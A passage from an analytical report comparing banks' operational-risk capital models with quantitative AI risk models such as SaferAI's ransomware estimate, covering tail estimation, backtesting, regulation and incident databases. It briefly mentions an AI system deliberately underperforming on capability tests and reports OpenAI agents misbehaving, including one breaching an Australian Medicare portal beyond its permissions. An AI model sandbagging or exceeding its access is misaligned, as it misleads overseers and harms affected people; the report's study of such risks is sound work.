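Unlike a bank's control factors, which were supposed to reward better controls, the indicators don't reflect safeguards. The cyber study assumes that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards and use everything it can do, so a developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would see no change in the estimate. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that attackers obtain unrestricted access. In the invented example, if there were a 50% chance that safeguards kept every attacker out, the expected harm would be the average of $27 million and $164 million, or about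 $96 million.

The largest difference from banks' operational risk is who suffers the loss. A bank that lost money to a rogue trader found the loss in its own accounts. When criminals use an AI model to attack a manufacturer, the manufacturer bears the loss and may never learn that they used AI, let alone whose model. Developers therefore have no loss records of their own to fit a curve to. The baseline figures are derived from public crime data through many judgements, and the estimates of AI's effect come almost entirely from experts or simulated experts.

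This also makes it hard to say how much of the harm to attribute to each developer. SaferAI compares a world in which attackers use AI with one in which they don't, and in the invented example the difference is $137 million a year. But if a rival's model is already available and has raised the harm to $140 million a year, releasing the new model adds only $24 million. A regulator concerned with the total and a developer deciding whether to release one model therefore need different numbers. This problem didn't arise in banks' models because each bank's losses were its own.

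### What the law requires

The European Union has the most explicit rules. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which they can meet by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may instead show compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement would start on 2 August 2026.

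A provider that follows the Code must model how a risk could arise and then estimate "the probability and severity of harm". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a simulation like SaferAI's, a set of bands like Wisakanto's and a reasoned description in words could all qualify. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that signatories will often need to use at least the state of the art. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code doesn't define the state of the art for these methods, and that experts don't agree on what it is. Basel II also left the choice of method open, but it fixed the quantity that every bank had to estimate.

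California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't require a numerical probability. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar disclosure duties, again without prescribing a risk model. New York has assigned oversight of developers to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

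The definition of harm affects what a developer has to model. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, ten groups carry out about 128 successful attacks a year even without AI, each causing less than $1 million in damage. AI could multiply the total damage many times without any single attack coming near SB 53's threshold. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that companies' own frameworks also focus on single large events, but that the EU Code's wording might cover AI that enables many smaller attacks.

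### What the numbers are for

Murray and colleagues describe three uses for their estimates. Defenders could see which stage of an attack AI helps most and spend their money there. Researchers could find the parameter that contributes most to the uncertainty and design a test for it. Regulators and developers could set limits on risk and work out which safeguards would keep a model's risk below them. Only the last use requires the total risk estimate to be roughly right. A ranking of attack stages could still be useful if every estimate were too high by the same factor.

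These estimates leave out the benefits of releasing a model, which also matter to the decision. The skills that help an attacker find a vulnerability also help a defender fix it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders too. The cyber study doesn't model how defenders would respond, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster.

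The most ambitious proposal, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), would have developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a fixed limit before certifying a system for release. The paper cites banking among the industries whose regulators require firms to estimate their risks. Under the proposal, a developer's own estimate would help determine whether it could sell its product, much as a bank's AMA model determined how much capital it had to hold. The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give developers' estimates this role.

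## Can a model estimate losses far rarer than its data?

In 2015 many American banks had at most 10 to 15 years of loss records, from which they had to estimate the size of a loss expected once in 1,000 years. Shevchenko and Peters calculated how much data a bank would need to estimate that figure directly from its records, without assuming a shape for the distribution of losses. If a bank had ten losses a year, drawn from a lognormal distribution with $\sigma = 2$, it would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records, to estimate the figure to within 10%. ORX's shared database then held some 350,000 losses of every kind, from 65 firms.

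A bank therefore had to fit a curve and extend it beyond its data, which magnified small errors in the fit. The earlier example bank, with ten losses a year, $\mu = 12$ and $\sigma = 2.5$, needs about €1.8 billion of capital. If $\sigma$ is 2.8 instead, it needs €5.4 billion. Yet the two curves are hard to tell apart where the bank has data. One loss in four exceeds €880,000 under the first and €1.08 million under the second.

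Ten years of records give this bank about 100 losses. The standard error of an estimated $\sigma$ is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2n}} = \frac{2.5}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.18,$$

so the estimate will fall between 2.15 and 2.85 in 95% of such ten-year periods. The corresponding capital figures run from €0.5 billion to €6.4 billion. Sampling error in $\mu$ widens the range a little, to between €450 million and €7 billion. This is close to the best case, because it assumes that the losses really are lognormal, that they are independent, and that the bank has recorded every one of them.

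### What the missing small losses do

With a reporting threshold of €10,000, the example bank would record only about 87 of its 100 losses. The missing losses are small, but they help determine the curve's shape. Without them, a curve with a low $\mu$ and a high $\sigma$ (many unseen small losses and a heavy tail) and one with a higher $\mu$ and a lower $\sigma$ can both fit the recorded losses well, yet imply very different capital. The 95% range for the example bank widens to between about €280 million and €11 billion, by the usual large-sample approximation.

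Ames and colleagues show this happening with the disguised records of a real American bank, which had fitted a lognormal curve to one category of loss. They compare maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, to climbing a hill whose height measures how well each pair of parameters fits the data. Ideally the hill has one sharp peak, but here the top was a long ridge, and pairs of values along it fitted almost equally well. Three points on the ridge implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion, and the bank had no good reason, based on its records, to prefer any of them.

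*Estimation of Truncated Data Samples in Operational Risk Modeling* (Ergashev, Pavlikov and colleagues, 2016) discusses reports that the likelihood can keep rising without reaching a maximum, so the fitting procedure never settles on an answer. A bank can avoid this by using a curve that starts at the threshold, which in effect assumes that there are no smaller losses. This makes the estimates more stable but usually overstates the capital the bank needs.

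### Why the average estimate is too high

Errors in $\sigma$ push the average capital estimate too high, even when the estimate of $\sigma$ is right on average. Suppose the example bank's true $\sigma$ is 2.5, and the bank is equally likely to estimate it as 2.2 or 2.8. The two capital figures are €580 million and €5.4 billion, which average €3.0 billion, about 70% more than the bank needs. Capital rises faster and faster as $\sigma$ increases, so an overestimate adds more than an equal underestimate takes away (Jensen's inequality).

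Opdyke (2014), in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, measured the effect by simulation. In one realistic case the true capital requirement was $391 million. He generated 1,000 sets of losses, estimated capital from each, and got an average of $640 million with a standard deviation of more than $834 million. He then repeated the exercise for many curves and sample sizes, each time with ten years of records. The average overstatement was:

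| Severity curve | About 150 losses | About 1,000 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, all losses recorded | 6% to 18% | 1.5% to 4% |
| Lognormal, small losses missing | 19% to 91% | 3% to 9% |
| Generalised Pareto, all losses recorded | 80% to 110% | 14% to 19% |

Categories with a couple of hundred losses or fewer were much more common than those with thousands, so the middle column is close to the situation most banks faced. Opdyke ran operational-risk modelling at GE Capital, a lender that faced these requirements and stood to gain from lower estimates, but anyone can check the results by rerunning the simulations with the same curves.

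Opdyke points out that the median estimate is about right, which means that roughly half of all estimates are too low. A few enormous overestimates produce the high average, so it does not show that most banks held too much capital. The low estimates fit the Basel Committee's statement that the AMA had left some banks with too little capital, even though the modellers themselves complained that it demanded too much.

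Opdyke proposed a correction that scales the estimate down according to the curve and the sample size. In his simulations it removed nearly all of the bias and some of the spread. But it can't help a bank that has picked the wrong curve, because the size of the correction depends on the curve. Other researchers doubted that any technique would be enough. In 2009, seven years before the Committee proposed to abolish the models, Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* whether the available losses, internal or external, could support a 99.9% figure. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and suggested changing the regulation instead.

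### Paying for other banks' fines

Adding external losses to their own gave banks more data for their models, but it also meant that one bank's disaster could raise another's capital requirement.

Suppose the example bank fits its severity curve to 100 losses and then adds one more, a €1 billion fine that another bank paid for rigging LIBOR. The estimate of $\mu$ barely moves, from 12 to 12.09, but $\sigma$ rises from 2.5 to 2.63. Capital rises from €1.8 billion to €3.2 billion, even though the bank may have had no part in setting LIBOR. In a pool of 1,000 losses, the same fine would raise capital by only about 6%, though a larger pool also contains more fines.

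Ames and colleagues explain that banks could rarely exclude other banks' losses that could not happen to them, because ORX removed the details of each loss to protect the bank that had reported it. Little remained beyond the region, the business line and the type of event. A bank might suspect that a huge new loss was a LIBOR fine, but it couldn't prove it. Some banks tried to exclude such losses on statistical grounds, but they seldom persuaded regulators. Missing losses also biased estimates downward. Shevchenko and Peters note that external databases typically lack the losses of firms that collapsed, which would include some of the worst.

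Horbenko and colleagues observe that five outliers among 5,000 losses are enough to make a 99.9% estimate meaningless, and that fitting a curve by maximum likelihood doesn't generally solve the problem. They recommend robust estimators, the standard statistical treatment for such data, which limit how far any single observation can move the result. A simple one would estimate $\sigma$ from only the middle half of the losses, so adding the LIBOR fine would leave the example bank's capital almost unchanged. But robust estimators lose some accuracy when the data do follow the assumed curve.

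In *Estimating operational risk capital*, Opdyke and Cavallo called one estimator of this kind a very promising alternative to maximum likelihood. But two years later, Opdyke wrote that robust methods did not seem to reduce the upward bias by much.

Ames and colleagues raise the more basic objection that in operational risk the outliers may be the most informative observations. If a bank limits the influence of its largest losses, it infers the size of a ruinous lawsuit mainly from ordinary ones. That works only if the same process produces both. Horbenko and colleagues concede that nobody can tell for certain whether a huge loss was a freak event or a sign of more to come. Robust statistics can make the capital figure stable, but it may still be wrong.

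### What if the damage has no natural limit?

SaferAI's ransomware model extrapolates from today's attackers to attackers with better tools, rather than to rare events, as a bank's model did. Its bounded range for damage is fairly reasonable because the direct cost to a small or medium-sized firm has a practical limit.

But Murray and colleagues intend to use the same method for biological weapons and for loss of control over AI systems, where nobody knows how large a loss could be. They acknowledge that ignoring how much individual losses vary probably understates the total risk when losses are heavy-tailed.

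The understatement can be large. In the invented ransomware example, the experts' bounded range gave an average of $6.83 million per attack. A lognormal loss with a median of $5 million and $\sigma = 2$ averages

$$5 \times e^{2^2/2} \approx \$36.9\text{ million}.$$

With 24 successful attacks a year, expected harm would rise from $164 million to $887 million.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the bounded curve. Under that lognormal curve, about one attack in four costs more than the experts' maximum of $20 million, so the experts would have to be badly wrong about ordinary attacks for it to be true. If the true curve puts only 5% of attacks above $20 million, then $\sigma$ is 0.84 and the average is $7.1 million, almost the same as the bounded curve's. So using a bounded curve barely changes the average if the experts' upper end is roughly right and nothing far worse can happen.

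Suppose the experts are right about 999 attacks in 1,000, but the other one spreads beyond its target from network to network and does $10 billion of damage. That possibility adds $10 million to the average damage per attack, more than doubling it. At 24 successful attacks a year, such an event would occur about once in 42 years, so a decade of perfect records would probably not include one. The experts' range for a typical attack could still be excellent.

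### Do the steps fail together?

The same example multiplied success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25% to get 5%. Those three numbers are uncertain and likely to be wrong in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that assuming parameters are independent is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection.

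Suppose that a system with a given benchmark score is equally likely to be weak or strong in practice. Attackers succeed at the three steps 30%, 20% and 10% of the time with a weak system, and 70%, 60% and 40% of the time with a strong one. The averages are still 50%, 40% and 25%. But the chance of succeeding at all three steps is 0.6% with the weak system and 16.8% with the strong one, which averages 8.7%, not 5%. If a strong system also attracts 110 criminal groups and a weak one only 50, expected harm is $385 million a year instead of $164 million, even though every average is the same as before.

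Dependence between the errors also widens the range. Independent errors of a factor of two in each of the four parameters gave a combined factor of only about four, because some errors offset others. If all four errors pushed the estimate in the same direction, the combined factor would be 16, and the range around $164 million would run from $10 million to $2.6 billion.

SaferAI's simulation partly accounts for this by using one expert's estimates at a time, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces a consistently pessimistic result. But within one expert's ranges, it doesn't link one parameter's error to another's. Murray and colleagues give an example of a link their model leaves out, which is that a higher chance of success ought to attract more attackers.

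Assuming independence can raise the estimate as well as lower it. Two independent ways into the network gave attackers a 44% chance of getting in. If monitoring tends to stop both or neither, the true figure is closer to 30%, the chance of getting in using only the better one. Assuming independence is more dangerous when an attack needs many steps in a row, as the most destructive attacks probably do.

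### Paths that nobody drew

A diagram of an attack includes only the routes that its designers thought of. Engineers who use such diagrams normally add a "leak" term, which is an allowance for success by some route not shown. If the leak probability is $\ell$, the chance of success by at least one route is

$$1 - (1 - \ell)(1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots$$

SaferAI set $\ell$ to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that it had not included every possible path.

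Leaving out unknown routes hardly changes the estimate for a common attack. A leak of 10%, meaning a 10% chance that some unknown route succeeds, would raise the chance of getting into the network from 44% to about 50%. But the omission can matter more than everything in the diagram when the event is a rare catastrophe. If two known routes each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it and the unknown ones together have a one-in-1,000 chance, the full risk is six times the modelled risk. As the known routes become safer, the estimate depends more on the size of the leak, which nobody has a good way to choose.

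Banks were better placed here because a fraud that nobody had imagined in a workshop still entered the loss records once it happened, and was then included in the data used to fit the curve. A model built entirely from scenarios has no such correction. Murray and colleagues accept that their choice of scenarios favours familiar kinds of attack, but they argue that new kinds are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument is reasonable for a one-year forecast of ordinary cybercrime, but much weaker for catastrophic risk, where the concern is largely about things that have not happened before.

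The estimates for every scenario also depend on accurate test results. If the testers failed to bring out all that an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately performed badly, all the estimates will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model explicitly included the probability of such an error, it would outweigh every other parameter.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models may in effect give a lower bound on risk, which is useful for comparing measures but less suitable for setting thresholds. Even with scenarios left out, though, the total may not be a lower bound, because the estimates for the included scenarios could be too high.

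### Ways around the problem

Ames and colleagues suggested that banks estimate a less extreme loss, such as the 95% quantile, and multiply it by a factor set by the regulator. Market-risk rules already multiplied a 99% figure by three or four. For the example bank, the single-loss approximation (which is rougher at this level) gives a one-in-20-year loss of about €102 million, so the factor needed to reach €1.8 billion is 17. With 100 losses, the capital figure then has a 95% range of €640 million to €4.9 billion, compared with €450 million to €7 billion for direct estimation.

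The improvement depends on the regulator knowing the right factor, which is 12 if the bank's true $\sigma$ is 2.2 and about 25 if it is 2.8. Scaling therefore moves the uncertainty about the tail from the bank's estimate to the regulator's multiplier.

The gain is larger if the regulator fixes the shape of the tail for all banks, which Ames and colleagues also proposed. If the example bank takes $\sigma = 2.5$ as given and estimates only $\mu$, its range narrows to between €1.1 billion and €2.9 billion. Regulators can see losses across the whole industry, so their estimate of the shape should be better than any single bank's. But a bad choice would give every bank the same error, as with the Basel Committee's own model.

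Neither proposal transfers well to catastrophic harm from AI, because both need a body of comparable events to estimate how much rarer the extreme ones are. Bank lawsuits range from trivial to ruinous and have broadly similar causes. But there is no reason to think we can estimate how often AI will help someone start an epidemic by counting ordinary phishing emails. A regulator could still impose a tail shape, but its choice would be based on how cautious it wants to be rather than on an estimate of the risk.

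Regulators could also base the requirement on the top of the uncertainty range. *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (2009) describes this for banks. The example bank would have to hold about €7 billion, four times the best estimate, but could lower that figure by collecting better data. This would give AI developers a similar reason to reduce uncertainty. But where there are no events to learn from, the top of the range may be so high that no system could pass, making the rule a ban until someone produced better evidence.

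Murray and colleagues advise modelling tail risks separately. Banks did this with the generalised Pareto distribution, but it didn't solve their problem because the shape parameter $\xi$ was so uncertain. With 50 losses above the threshold and a true $\xi$ of 0.8, the 95% range for the estimate runs from about 0.3 to 1.3. For AI, a separate tail model would consist mostly of expert judgements about specific catastrophes. It would still be better than a bounded curve, because the modeller would have to state a probability for the worst outcomes instead of setting it to zero by choosing that curve.

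If the damage has no known limit, the choice of what to estimate also matters. Suppose losses start at $1 million, and a loss ten times as large is only about six times rarer. This corresponds to a $\xi$ of 1.25, at which the average loss is infinite. Horbenko and colleagues cite evidence that pooled bank losses may have a tail this heavy. In practice something limits the damage, but the average then depends on where the modeller puts the limit. With a maximum of $1 billion the average loss is about $12 million, and with a maximum of $1 trillion it is about $59 million. Expected annual harm, SaferAI's main result, is therefore the wrong quantity for such a risk. The probability of exceeding a stated level, such as $1 billion or 50 deaths, is still hard to estimate, but it depends little on how bad the worst case is, so people who disagree about the worst case can discuss the same number.

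Ranking risks or safeguards is the least demanding use of a model. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the same intervention first. This holds when the uncertain part of the model affects all the options equally. If two safeguards both reduce the number of ransomware attacks, the one that prevents more attacks is better whether an average attack costs $7 million or $37 million.

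The ranking can fail when one safeguard deals with common harms and another with catastrophic ones. Suppose the first would save $82 million a year by halving the $164 million of ordinary ransomware damage, and the second would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the disaster would otherwise happen once in 1,000 years, the second safeguard saves an average of $50 million a year and ranks below the first, but at once in 300 years it saves $167 million and ranks above it. Records of ordinary attacks can't show which frequency is right.

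## Can the estimates be checked against what happens?

A supervisor could still trust an estimate that goes far beyond its data if similar estimates had turned out right in the past. Backtesting checks this by comparing a model's past predictions with what then happened. For a bank's 99.9% figure, a year in which losses exceed the figure is called a breach.

If a bank's model is exactly right, the chance of ten years without a breach is

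$$0.999^{10} \approx 99\%.$$

If the figure is much too low, so that the true chance of a breach is one in 100 each year, the chance of a clean decade is still

$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\%.$$

With an error of that size, the earlier example bank, which has ten lognormal losses a year, would hold about €370 million of capital instead of €1.8 billion. After a decade, its supervisor would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

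A supervisor who starts by thinking the two cases equally likely should, after ten years without a breach, put the chance that the model is right at only 52%. A breach in that decade would be much stronger evidence, because it is almost ten times as likely under the bad model. It would raise the chance that the model is bad to 91%. But even if the model is bad, the supervisor would have to wait about 300 years for a 95% chance of seeing a breach.

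Market-risk models are much easier to check because they estimate losses for a single day. Losses should exceed a correct 99% daily estimate on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on about 25, the estimate is failing ten times as often as it should. Longer horizons leave few observations to check against. *The Credibility Theory applied to backtesting Counterparty Credit Risk* (2014), which concerns the risk that the other side of a derivatives contract defaults, had 11 observations for a one-year horizon and only five for a two-year horizon. In a 2018 Federal Reserve note, *Is Operational Risk Regulation Forward-looking and Sensitive to Current Risks?*, Migueis calls the 99.9th percentile of yearly operational losses "an unachievable statistical standard".

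Modellers can test a less extreme figure instead. *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026) uses the 90% level, which losses should exceed about one time in ten. This test can expose a model that gets ordinary bad years wrong. But a model that left out rogue traders could easily pass, because the experts in the earlier example expected one only every 20 years.

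### Pooling the banks

Thirty banks provide 300 bank-years of evidence in a decade. If all their models are right, the chance of no breach at any bank is 74%. If the true breach rate is one per 100 bank-years, that chance is 5%. A supervisor could learn something useful about the 30 models as a group, though not about any one of them.

That calculation assumes that breaches at different banks are independent. Suppose instead that breaches happen only in crises, that one year in 20 is a crisis, and that each bank then has a 20% chance of a breach. The average breach rate is still one in 100, but 60% of decades pass without a breach at any bank. Adding more banks barely changes this, because the supervisor can observe breaches only in a crisis, and most decades have none.

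### The legal losses after 2008

Operational losses did rise sharply. US regulators' fines and penalties on financial institutions nearly doubled between 2012 and 2014, to $61.7 billion, according to Ames and colleagues. *Huge settlements overwhelm op risk models* compares one of these losses with the scenarios that regulators collected from banks in 2008. The largest money-laundering loss in those scenarios was €120 million. HSBC later paid a penalty of $1.9 billion, more than ten times as much.

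One huge loss is weak evidence that a bank's probabilities were wrong, since even a correct model allows for an occasional disaster. But if no bank in the collection had considered a loss even a tenth as large, the experts had probably underestimated how severely regulators could punish banks.

*Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) notes that the loss-distribution model's independence assumptions extend to losses in different years. The mortgage cases strained these assumptions because one lending boom led to claims against many banks over how they had made loans, packaged them into securities and foreclosed on them, and the claims took years to settle. In the records of 74 large banks, the paper found that the amounts lost to improper business practices jumped, while the number of such losses did not. A bank that had fitted its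 severity curve to the calm years would therefore have misjudged the size of its losses even if it had predicted their number perfectly.

Dionne and Saissi Hassani (2015), in *Hidden Markov Regimes in Operational Loss Data*, found statistical support for modelling American banks' losses from 2001 to 2010 as a mixture of regimes, including a separate high-loss regime during the financial crisis. Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2008), in *The Determinants of Operational Losses*, also found clustering in 1,159 publicly reported losses at 157 US firms between 1980 and 2003. Even after they allowed each firm's loss rate to vary with its own condition and with the economy, some kinds of loss, including fraud, clustered more tightly than their model predicted.

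More reassuringly, Carrivick and Cope found in *Effects of the financial crisis on banking operational losses* that the crisis affected only a few business lines, loss categories and types of bank, and that the effects usually looked like temporary anomalies in a steady decline. That supports using old records for card fraud or processing errors. But improper business practices, the category that changed, accounted for $180 billion of the more than $230 billion in operational losses at 38 large US banks between 2000 and 2017, according to Curti and Migueis in *The information value of past losses in operational risk*.

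The losses also came late. Aldasoro and colleagues found that an event took an average of 435 days to appear in a bank's accounts, and 827 days if it involved improper business practices. Losses peaked in 2009 by date of discovery and in 2011 by accounting date. An estimate of the risk a bank was taking in 2006 could therefore look sound for several years. A tester can assign each loss to the year of the misconduct, but must then wait for the courts. Using the accounting date instead means testing the 2011 model on behaviour from before the crisis. The delay can also be much longer than the average. *Op risk capital* cites a Hong Kong fine on UBS, a Swiss bank, for failings on a share prospectus from a decade earlier.

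Banks often pay for losses from a business after they have left it. They cut back their subprime lending after 2008 and argued that capital models should no longer count the losses from it. Migueis explains why US supervisors resisted. Suppose a bank loses €1 billion every ten years, each time from a new cause, and closes the business responsible. If it then deletes the loss as irrelevant, its records will never contain a €1 billion loss, and its model will always underestimate the risk. But if it keeps the loss, it holds capital partly for a danger it has removed.

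### Do past losses predict later ones?

Federal Reserve economists have tested predictions of losses that are large but not extreme. Curti and Migueis (2016), in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses*, used about 220 bank-years of data from 31 large US banks to try to predict the 95th percentile of the next year's losses. They could expect losses to exceed that percentile in about 11 bank-years, compared with a fraction of one at the 99.9th percentile.

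The best predictor was the number of past losses. With a bank's size, its borrowing, supervisors' rating of its management and the state of the economy held constant, one more loss a year above $100,000 was associated with a 95th percentile about $4.6 million higher. The 95th percentile calculated with a simplified loss-distribution model was not a significant predictor once the other factors were taken into account, and supervisors' ratings did little better.

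When Curti and Migueis compared each bank with its own average, higher estimates from the simplified model even tended to be followed by lower losses. They suggest this is because a bank rarely has two huge losses within a short sample. The model's estimate jumps after the first, and a quieter period usually follows.

A plain count of losses beat a basic version of the method that regulators had trusted to set capital. This isn't quite a test of the banks' own models, because the basic version reused recorded losses instead of fitting a heavy-tailed curve, and it stopped at the 95th percentile.

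Their later paper, which uses 300,549 losses from 38 banks, gives more support for using past losses to predict future ones. A bank whose average losses over the past year were 1% higher could expect losses 0.51% higher in the next quarter, again after allowing for size and other characteristics. Separating the number of losses from their average size improved the prediction further. Curti and Migueis think that past losses reflect factors missing from a bank's accounts, such as the quality of its controls and its appetite for risk. Consistent with this, past losses did little to predict future damage to buildings, which depends more on the weather than on the bank's controls.

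Total losses helped the prediction only if they were from the past three years, whereas the Basel formula gives equal weight to losses from all of the past ten years.

*Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* offers a cruder check by comparing the 20 banks with the largest losses in 2012 with the top 20 in 2022. Seven banks were on both lists. All seven were very large, so the overlap may reflect little more than size. Curti and Migueis's results are better evidence because they adjusted for size. But the 2012 list also includes four banks that suffered massive frauds by senior executives, and none survived. Past losses can help predict next year's total at a bank that continues to operate, but a bank destroyed by its first massive fraud has no similar earlier losses on which to base a prediction.

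### AI has no comparable record

The catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, so nobody can compare their predicted and actual frequency. Murray and colleagues note that biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks puts an upper limit on how likely they can be. This limit is loose, because 20 years without an attack are still compatible with a constant chance as high as 14% a year at the usual 95% confidence level. Useful AI assistance has existed for only a few years, and three years without an attack would be compatible with a chance as high as 63% a year. Pooling data from different developers doesn't help, because they would all be counting the same epidemics.

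AI capabilities can also change a lot before a bank-style backtest would have collected one yearly observation. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, rather than skill at hacking. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, humans could solve every environment and the best AI models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, it scored 100%.

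Fast progress can also leave an indicator unable to measure further improvement. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber study, was close to that point by February 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model solved nearly all the tasks when it had 30 attempts at each. The model solved about two-thirds of CyberGym, a newer benchmark based on real software vulnerabilities, so CyberGym could still measure some improvement.

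Once systems reach the maximum score on a benchmark, the risk estimate stops rising. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the estimate is about $590 million of damage a year for a system that solves the hardest tasks and for any stronger system. Modellers can switch to a harder benchmark, but the experts then have to make new estimates, and a change in the risk estimate between two years may reflect the new questions rather than any change in risk.

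Modellers could partly correct for AI systems improving after an estimate is made. At the end of a year, they could give SaferAI's model the scores of the systems that attackers actually had and compare its estimate with that year's damage. This would test the link between capability and harm without requiring anyone to have predicted how fast AI would improve.

### What can be checked within a year

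Murray and colleagues propose comparing a model's estimates with yearly damage figures. If the model predicts a tenfold increase and the figures show no change, the modellers should review it. For the ransomware scenario, however, the middle 90% of results with the AI of autumn 2025 runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion. The estimate without AI, $102 million, is well inside that range, so a year with no increase wouldn't contradict the model.

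The number of attacks would make a sharper test. The study's most likely values imply about 128 successful attacks a year without AI and about 284 with the AI of autumn 2025. If attacks are independent and the true average is 128, the yearly count will fall between about 106 and 150 in 95% of years, so a single year's count could distinguish the two cases. The study's figure for the number of criminal groups is a rough guess, so someone would have to count attacks the same way before and after. Even then, a rise could have other causes, such as weaker policing.

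Modellers should say in advance what they expect to see, because the same statistics can later be used to support opposite views. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded software vulnerabilities by mid-November, an increase that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. Someone could cite the doubled total as evidence that AI helps attackers, or the steady share as evidence that it doesn't. But a steady share of a doubled total means that the number of exploited flaws also doubled, to roughly 1,400 from 700 or fewer. Neither figure directly tests SaferAI's parameters, since defenders find many of the flaws and the damage depends on which ones go unfixed.

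Uplift trials give direct evidence of how much AI helps people do a task, unlike benchmark scores, and they don't require waiting for real attacks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

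But a trial can find "no significant difference" even when the effect is large, if few people succeed. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a procedure without AI and 10% can with it. A trial with 153 people in two equal groups would detect that doubling only about one time in five. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it also can't rule out substantial help from the models of late 2026. Repeating the trial on each new generation of models would be more informative than running a single large one, but laboratory trials take months, and developers may release another model before the results are ready.

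### What an incident database would gain and miss

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*. Risk modellers now lack a shared database of such cases. With one, they could see which failures recur, add routes to harm that their diagrams had left out, and check whether experts had considered those failures likely.

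Nineteen cases don't give a rate, though, without the number of tasks the agents carried out. It is also unclear why so many cases date from May and June. The agents may have behaved worse then, or OpenAI may have looked harder.

Chernobai and colleagues describe the same problem in public records of bank losses. The rate at which losses appear in a database is the true rate multiplied by the chance that a loss becomes public. If recorded losses double, either factor may have changed. The researchers were less worried about their own data because most reports came from regulators, courts and customers rather than from the banks. Many incidents inside an AI company have no outside witness, so a database of AI incidents would depend more on what the developer notices and decides to disclose.

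One of OpenAI's cases did affect outsiders, and they still learned of it late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that nobody told the government until September. A database compiled in August from public reports would have missed the case. Banks took much longer, an average of 827 days, to book losses from improper business practices, but three months is long enough for a developer to release a new model with the same fault.

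The case might not have entered a bank-style loss database, because ORX's members report losses above €20,000 and the breach's direct effects may have been too small. Australia's prime minister described them as minor, though he called the incident "completely unacceptable". An AI database would therefore need to record what the agent did and what access it gained, as well as the money lost. It would also need a common definition of an incident, so that a developer with thorough monitoring didn't look more dangerous than one that rarely checked.

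With those details and a count of tasks, researchers could repeat Curti and Migueis's test to see whether developers with many minor incidents later have more serious ones. At banks, the number of ordinary losses was a better guide to later losses than the size of the largest. The same may hold for agents that exceed their permissions, because weak controls could produce both small and large failures. It is less likely to hold for a terrorist's use of AI to start an epidemic, which need not begin with a misbehaving agent.

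## Can expert estimates make up for missing data?

When nobody has recorded the losses that matter, a modeller can still ask people who know the business to estimate them. Hall argued early on, in *Quantifying operational risk using expert opinions*, that such opinions could partly make up for loss databases that were too new to be of much use. At many banks, scenarios built from expert opinions came to account for more than half of the capital figure.

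There is little published evidence on how accurate those scenarios were. Shevchenko and Peters called scenario analysis "very subjective" and wrote in 2013 that studies of expert elicitation for loss-distribution models were scarce. HSBC's money-laundering penalty was more than ten times the largest such loss in the 2008 scenarios, but one case isn't enough to tell how far off scenarios usually were.

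### Biases in the workshop

Practitioners have described what tends to go wrong with expert estimates but have not measured it. *What insurers can learn from banks on scenario analysis* warns of overconfidence about extreme events and of anchoring, which here means starting from last year's assessment. The Actuary Magazine's *Calculated Risk* adds herding, or believing something because many others do, and "denial bias", in which experts feel uncomfortable answering questions about their own potential losses or errors. In the rogue-trader workshop, the head of the derivatives desk may not want to believe that anyone there could hide a position, and the back-office staff may not want to contradict a senior colleague.

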